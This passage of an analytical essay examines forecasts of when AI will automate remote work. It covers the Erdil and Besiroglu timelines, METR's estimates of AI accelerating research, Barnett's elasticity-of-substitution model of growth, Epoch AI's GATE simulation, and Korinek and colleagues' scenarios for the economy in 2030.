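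Erdil gives about a 10% chance to one precise version of this, in which algorithms improve ten times faster than they do now for at least a few months in the next decade, while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He puts the chance at about 50% if his objections fail. Together, these estimates imply that he is about 80% confident in the objections, which is high for arguments he considers weak.

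Besides doubting that AI can do a researcher's whole job, he argues that automated researchers would run short of chips. A million of them would have to test their ideas with the computing power that a few thousand people use today. Many important improvements also work only in very large models, so researchers can't find them with small experiments.

As evidence for this, Besiroglu told Patel that progress in AI algorithms sped up at about the same time as the growth in computing power, and that most important innovations came from labs with many chips. Several of these innovations were ways to use hardware better, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power, and that two trends rising together doesn't prove that one causes the other. Erdil answered that a shortage of either ideas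 or chips can hold a lab back, so a badly run lab can waste its advantage in chips.

Patel also described a small survey by Kokotajlo, who asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power. They expected to make about a third as much. If AIs doing this research thought 30 times as fast as people and shared today's chips, each would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. If the survey answers are right, these AIs would progress ten times as fast as people do now (30 × 1/3), which is the acceleration that Erdil considers unlikely. Erdil objected that a researcher who lost most of their chips could still borrow ideas from colleagues who kept theirs, so the answers may not hold if the whole field is short of chips, which no one has tested.

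Critics also object that Erdil's forecast leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than people. He mentions that scarce chips might go to replacing the most productive workers first, but dismisses this because it had not yet raised revenue per chip. The critics' argument is stronger than the one he dismisses, because a lab can already pay extra to run a model much faster. If speed is especially valuable in AI research, labs will use their chips there long before anyone automates the last office jobs, and by then the AI doing those jobs may be far better than a person. To answer this objection, Erdil has to show that faster thinking would soon stop helping because experiments couldn't keep up. He may be right about that, but his comparison of chips with brains isn't relevant to it.

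### How much AI already speeds up research

METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. A factor of 1.7 is far below Erdil's factor of ten, but he didn't expect algorithms to improve substantially faster until AI had automated much of the economy, and if METR is right, that has already begun.

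Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* takes a position between the two camps. It raises the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Much of the recent improvement was on large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI research requires coming up with experiments, many of which are expensive to run, so this progress may only partly carry over to it.

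### Besiroglu, his colleagues and later revisions

When Patel asked in April 2025 when to expect a drop-in replacement for remote workers, Erdil said around 2045 for an AI that could do literally everything people do remotely. Besiroglu suggested taking off five years, or 20%, which gives about 2040. Both estimates are shorter than the 30 years in the interview's title.

Besiroglu reasoned from the number of major abilities that AI still lacked. Over the previous decade, AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning, or about one ability every three years. Each took around three orders of magnitude more training computation. Remote work might also need coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound. At the old pace, these three would take nine years. But they would also need nine more orders of magnitude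 of computation, and Besiroglu thought the world could afford only three or four before AI took up a sizeable share of its output. Progress might therefore slow, though the date depends on how one divides up abilities, and several could arrive together.

He was also sceptical of Aschenbrenner's view that models already have most of the intelligence they need and that developers only have to unhobble them. Someone could have said the same about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but no amount of added tools would have made it write essays. Besiroglu expected independent action to take years of hard work on hardware, data and training, and then to look easy in hindsight, as reasoning does now. He said he would change his mind if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion a year, but not if it reached only $100 billion, which he already gave a 40% chance.

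Besiroglu, Erdil and Matthew Barnett had just founded Mechanize, in which Patel had invested. Besiroglu wanted to bring about a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Their dates were late by the standards of Epoch AI, where Erdil said many colleagues expected automation much sooner. Erdil and Barnett had debated their own differences on its podcast that March, under the title *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*

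FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares successive forecasts by well-known researchers and finds that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu among the exceptions. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 also moved it earlier. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By March METR's estimate of this task length had jumped from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long.

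Erdil has changed his forecast too. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he gave 2040 as his median for "full automation". If that means remote work, his date has moved about five years earlier in 19 months. If it includes physical work, his date for remote work is probably earlier still. He also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In 2025, Erdil gave a 10% chance to a similar event over a period about five times as long.

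One of Erdil's new predictions makes his 2040 date harder to understand. In 2023 he said he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI quickly learned to play an unfamiliar type of video game. In 2025 he still thought AI was very far from playing an arbitrary new game from the online store Steam. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027. If he expects to see such evidence within a year, he should already have moved most of the way towards Kokotajlo's view, so either he now gives that evidence less weight or his median should be even earlier.

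## What automating remote work would do to the economy

The wealth gained from fully automating remote work would depend largely on the work AI still couldn't do. Suppose our accountant spends four days a week on desk work and one visiting clients. AI takes over the desk work, but every client still needs a visit. If she keeps visiting one day a week, her firm can serve no more clients than before. If she visits clients all five days, it can serve five times as many, but running more AI agents won't raise that number. If clients accept a video call instead, visits no longer limit how many the firm can serve.

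The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output, but if it is above 1, the more plentiful kind can largely replace the scarcer kind. Estimates of how automating remote work would affect growth depend heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

### Barnett's two cases

In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett describes the US economy with a standard formula:

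Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is remote labour, N is all other labour, and A is the level of technology, which he holds fixed. The weight on remote labour, α, is 0.34, the share of tasks he found to be remote. He models automation as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in R, and assumes that half of the displaced workers move to in-person work. If 34 workers in every 100 are remote, 17 of them join the other 66, so N rises by about 26%.

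In his pessimistic case σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. If we set today's output and both kinds of labour to 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As R grows, 0.34/R shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9 times today's level. Near that limit, further AI workers add almost nothing.

In Barnett's optimistic case, σ is 10 and output grows more than tenfold. He thinks a tenfold increase is probable and a hundredfold increase possible. Over a decade, a doubling of output means growth of just over 7% a year, and a tenfold increase means more than 25% a year.

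Putting other values of σ into his formula shows where the results diverge. The table gives output as a multiple of today's.

| σ | 100 times as much remote labour | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

With 100 times as much remote labour, economic output depends heavily on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work, is above or below 1, but very little on whether it is 4 or 10.

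If each kind of labour is paid according to what it adds to output, the formula also determines how much AI earns. With σ at 0.5 and 100 times as much remote labour, total pay for remote work falls from 34% of today's output to about 1.2%. AI could then do all remote work without its revenue coming near the $20 trillion that Erdil uses as his target.

With σ at 10, the same increase leaves in-person workers with under 4% of all income. Farming has shrunk to 1–2% of US output because machines made food plentiful. In Barnett's optimistic case, building, nursing and haulage also shrink as a share of the economy, but they do so even though they are the scarce part of it. That could happen only if people were content to replace most of what these workers provide with the products of remote work.

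Barnett estimates that the ten billion AI workers in his scenario would need about 250 million H100 chips, which he thinks manufacturers could supply by the early 2030s. He assumes that each AI worker uses a tenth of the computation that Erdil attributes to a human brain. With Erdil's figure, the same workforce would need 2.5 billion chips.

### Can remote work replace the rest?

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ comes from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He attributes much of that fall to people who stopped working altogether. Fitting his formula to US data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, though he says to take the exact value "with a huge grain of salt".

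However, the pandemic mostly tested whether people could do the same tasks from somewhere else. Accountants did their usual work from home, while shops, hospitals and warehouses kept their staff on site. This did not show whether much more accounting could make up for fewer nurses. A reply on the EA Forum, a discussion site, adds that the work that moved online was the work best suited to it, and that huge government spending propped up output.

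Barnett accepts that the small fall in output may instead mean that more work can be done remotely than his 34% suggests. He argues that this hardly matters, since automating a larger share would also have a very large effect. But if 60% of work could be done remotely and σ were 0.5, his formula would cap output at about 4.4 times today's level, less than half the tenfold growth he considers probable.

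His second piece of evidence is how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lie between 1 and 3, and that the true value may be nearer 4 because low estimates were more likely to be published. This is better evidence than the pandemic, because it concerns different kinds of work. But some skilled work, such as surgery, has to be done in person, and many call-centre workers need little training and can work from home. No country has multiplied its skilled workforce by 100 in a decade, so we also can't know from these studies whether σ would stay the same if one did.

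The reply on the EA Forum shows how σ could start high and then collapse. In its example, the economy consists of accountants and bricklayers. Each trade needs a nearly fixed mix of remote and in-person labour, but customers switch easily between accounting and brickwork. When remote labour gets cheaper, so does accounting, and customers buy more of it and less brickwork. For a while, remote labour seems to replace in-person labour easily. Once almost everyone has switched to accounting, the in-person part of accounting limits output.

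In one version of this example, σ begins at about 10 and output still stops at 2.3 times its starting level. That version requires customers to treat brickwork and accounting as almost interchangeable, which is unrealistic. In another version, accounting is 99% remote and output grows about fiftyfold. The example doesn't establish where the real ceiling is, but it shows that the ceiling could be low even if σ is high today.

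Barnett's pessimistic case isn't a firm lower limit either. He takes the value of 0.5 from studies of how people trade off food against other goods, and some estimates of how easily industries can replace one input with another are much closer to zero. On the other hand, remote jobs pay better than average, and setting α to 0.46, Dingel and Neiman's estimate of remote jobs' share of wages, would raise the ceiling in the pessimistic case from 1.9 to about 2.6.

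Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. His likely examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and delivering goods, most of which need people or machines on site. His examples of work the economy could grow without include literature, design and customer support, much of which is remote. If these examples are right, σ is probably low for very large increases in remote labour. Restrepo expects AI to take over every bottleneck eventually, but he assumes it can also control machines.

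The best reply to the pessimists is that remote work includes engineering and research, so AI could design better robots and relieve the shortage of in-person labour. Barnett's formula leaves this out because it holds technology fixed, which is why he considers even his optimistic case conservative. How quickly this would help depends on how fast people could build and test the robots, which is partly physical work.

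### How GATE works

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which simulates the world economy. According to Epoch AI, Erdil started the project, Besiroglu coordinated it and Barnett helped choose its settings. Barnett's formula compares the economy before and after automation, while GATE simulates the years in between.

The simulation runs as a loop. Investment in chips and research increases the supply of effective compute. Some of this compute goes into training, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers", which do those tasks alongside people. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into chips and research.

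The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), links compute to automation with a simple rule. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once compute reaches 10^36.5 FLOP. The share begins to rise at about 10^30.56 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of percentage points. Between those two points, the share of tasks AI can do is:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀C − 30.56)/(36.5 − 30.56)

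If C is 10^33.5, the fraction is 2.94/5.94, or 0.495, and f is about 0.55. AI can do 55% of tasks.

C includes a bonus for letting a model think longer when it is used. At the default settings, this bonus can add up to 2.5 orders of magnitude, so a training run of 10^31 effective FLOP would be enough to automate 55% of tasks. That is 200,000 times the size of the largest run at the start of 2025. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as in the trend Aschenbrenner extrapolated, developers would automate 55% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. Erdil's own median for full automation is later than 2033.

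The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in GATE may pass 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. This is because the economy can add digital workers as fast as it can build and improve chips, while the human workforce hardly grows.

Potlogea and Ho then assumed less favourable conditions, in which AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how far automation will go, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

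### What GATE implies for remote work alone

These results don't show what automating remote work would do, because GATE has no separate category for it. The model ranks all tasks by how much compute AI needs to do them. In the model, AI with enough compute can therefore lay bricks without a body. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, acknowledges that in practice AI would probably need extra equipment such as robots.

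GATE also differs from Barnett's preferred case in how easily one task can substitute for another. Its default ρ is −0.65, which gives a σ of about 0.6. The team chose this value by averaging published estimates for whole economies. Users can set ρ only between −5 and −0.2, which limits σ to about 0.83 at most. This range excludes the values of σ that Barnett considers most likely, although he helped set up the model.

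We can use GATE's ρ to calculate the effect of automation stopping at Barnett's 34% of tasks, though Epoch AI has not published this calculation. Suppose labour is initially spread evenly over all tasks, and AI then supplies unlimited labour for 34% of them. If nobody changes jobs, the economy's total labour input rises by a factor of 0.66^(−1/0.65), or about 1.9. If displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/0.66 times as many people, and the total rises by a factor of about 2.9.

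Output would at first rise proportionally less than labour, because workers also need buildings and machines. In GATE, output grows with labour to the power of 0.65 when everything else is fixed. The two increases in labour would therefore multiply output by about 1.5 and 2, and by more as investment caught up.

Even with all the investment it needed, an economy growing at 20% a year would reach the limit of a 2.9-fold gain in about six years and of a 1.9-fold gain in about three and a half. In GATE, growth continues beyond that because AI automates more tasks, including physical ones. If AI automated only remote work, this σ would allow at most a few years of very fast growth, followed by a slowdown. Barnett gets tenfold growth from remote work alone only by assuming a much higher σ.

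### How far to trust GATE

Epoch AI says it does not consider GATE's results its own forecasts, and that the model is most useful for studying broad patterns. Some of the model's numbers are unrealistic. Under its default settings, the world spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho call the model's 23% growth rate for 2027 "extremely unlikely".

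One cause is that GATE has a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls all investment and wants to maximise people's long-term welfare. Real companies compete, keep secrets and can't capture all the benefits of what they develop. By default, the planner also knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, although nobody knows this in reality.

GATE takes that threshold from a 2020 report by Cotra, who estimated it partly by comparing AI with human brains and evolution. GATE gives 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP as the plausible range. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, full automation would come eight years later at the top of that range than at the bottom. GATE also assumes that developers will always have enough training data, which could make its dates too early, especially for physical tasks where data are expensive to collect.

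Another omission makes GATE's growth rates too low. The model includes better chips and AI algorithms but no other technological progress, so AI never invents a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Potlogea and Ho conclude that we shouldn't be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. Their conclusion is reasonable for AI that can eventually do everything, but it gives little support for explosive growth from automating remote work alone.

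### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, is closer to the question of remote work because it assumes AI affects only cognitive work. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The occupations the paper counts as cognitive employ 62% of US workers. This group is much broader than remote workers, since it includes teachers, nurses and shop staff. The paper sets σ at 0.5, as in Barnett's pessimistic case.

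The paper presents three scenarios for the start of 2030 but gives no probabilities for them. It assumes that the US economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Scenario | Share of all work done with AI | GDP growth per year | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 32% higher |

The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth. According to *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), it would raise annual output in January 2030 from $33.6 trillion to $34.1 trillion, while the extreme scenario would raise it to $44.4 trillion.

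In the extreme scenario, AI can help with half of all work, and firms use it for 60% of that. The growth rate is 15.4%, compared with at least 20% in GATE when half of tasks are automatable, though both models treat tasks as complements. Much of the difference comes from how much AI adds to each task. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI makes a task about 2.2 times as productive, whereas in GATE the number of digital workers can keep growing until the task is no longer scarce. Korinek and colleagues also assume that firms may be slow to adopt AI, which makes Aschenbrenner's sudden "sonic boom" less likely.

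In the extreme scenario, the economy grows fast, but nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI. Wages in other occupations are about 34% higher because those workers are scarce. If AI automated our accountant's desk work, she might do better by moving to hands-on work, but Korinek and colleagues expect such moves to be slow and difficult.

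Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, partly because discoveries take years to accumulate. This weakens the hope that automated researchers would quickly remove the physical limits on growth. But they leave out some of the ways research could speed up automation, and they call their estimate a likely lower bound. They also exclude rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

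By their estimates, people were doing about 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026. That share would have to triple by 2030 to match the modest scenario and grow about twentyfold to match the extreme one. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so AI's small effects on employment so far are compatible with any of them.
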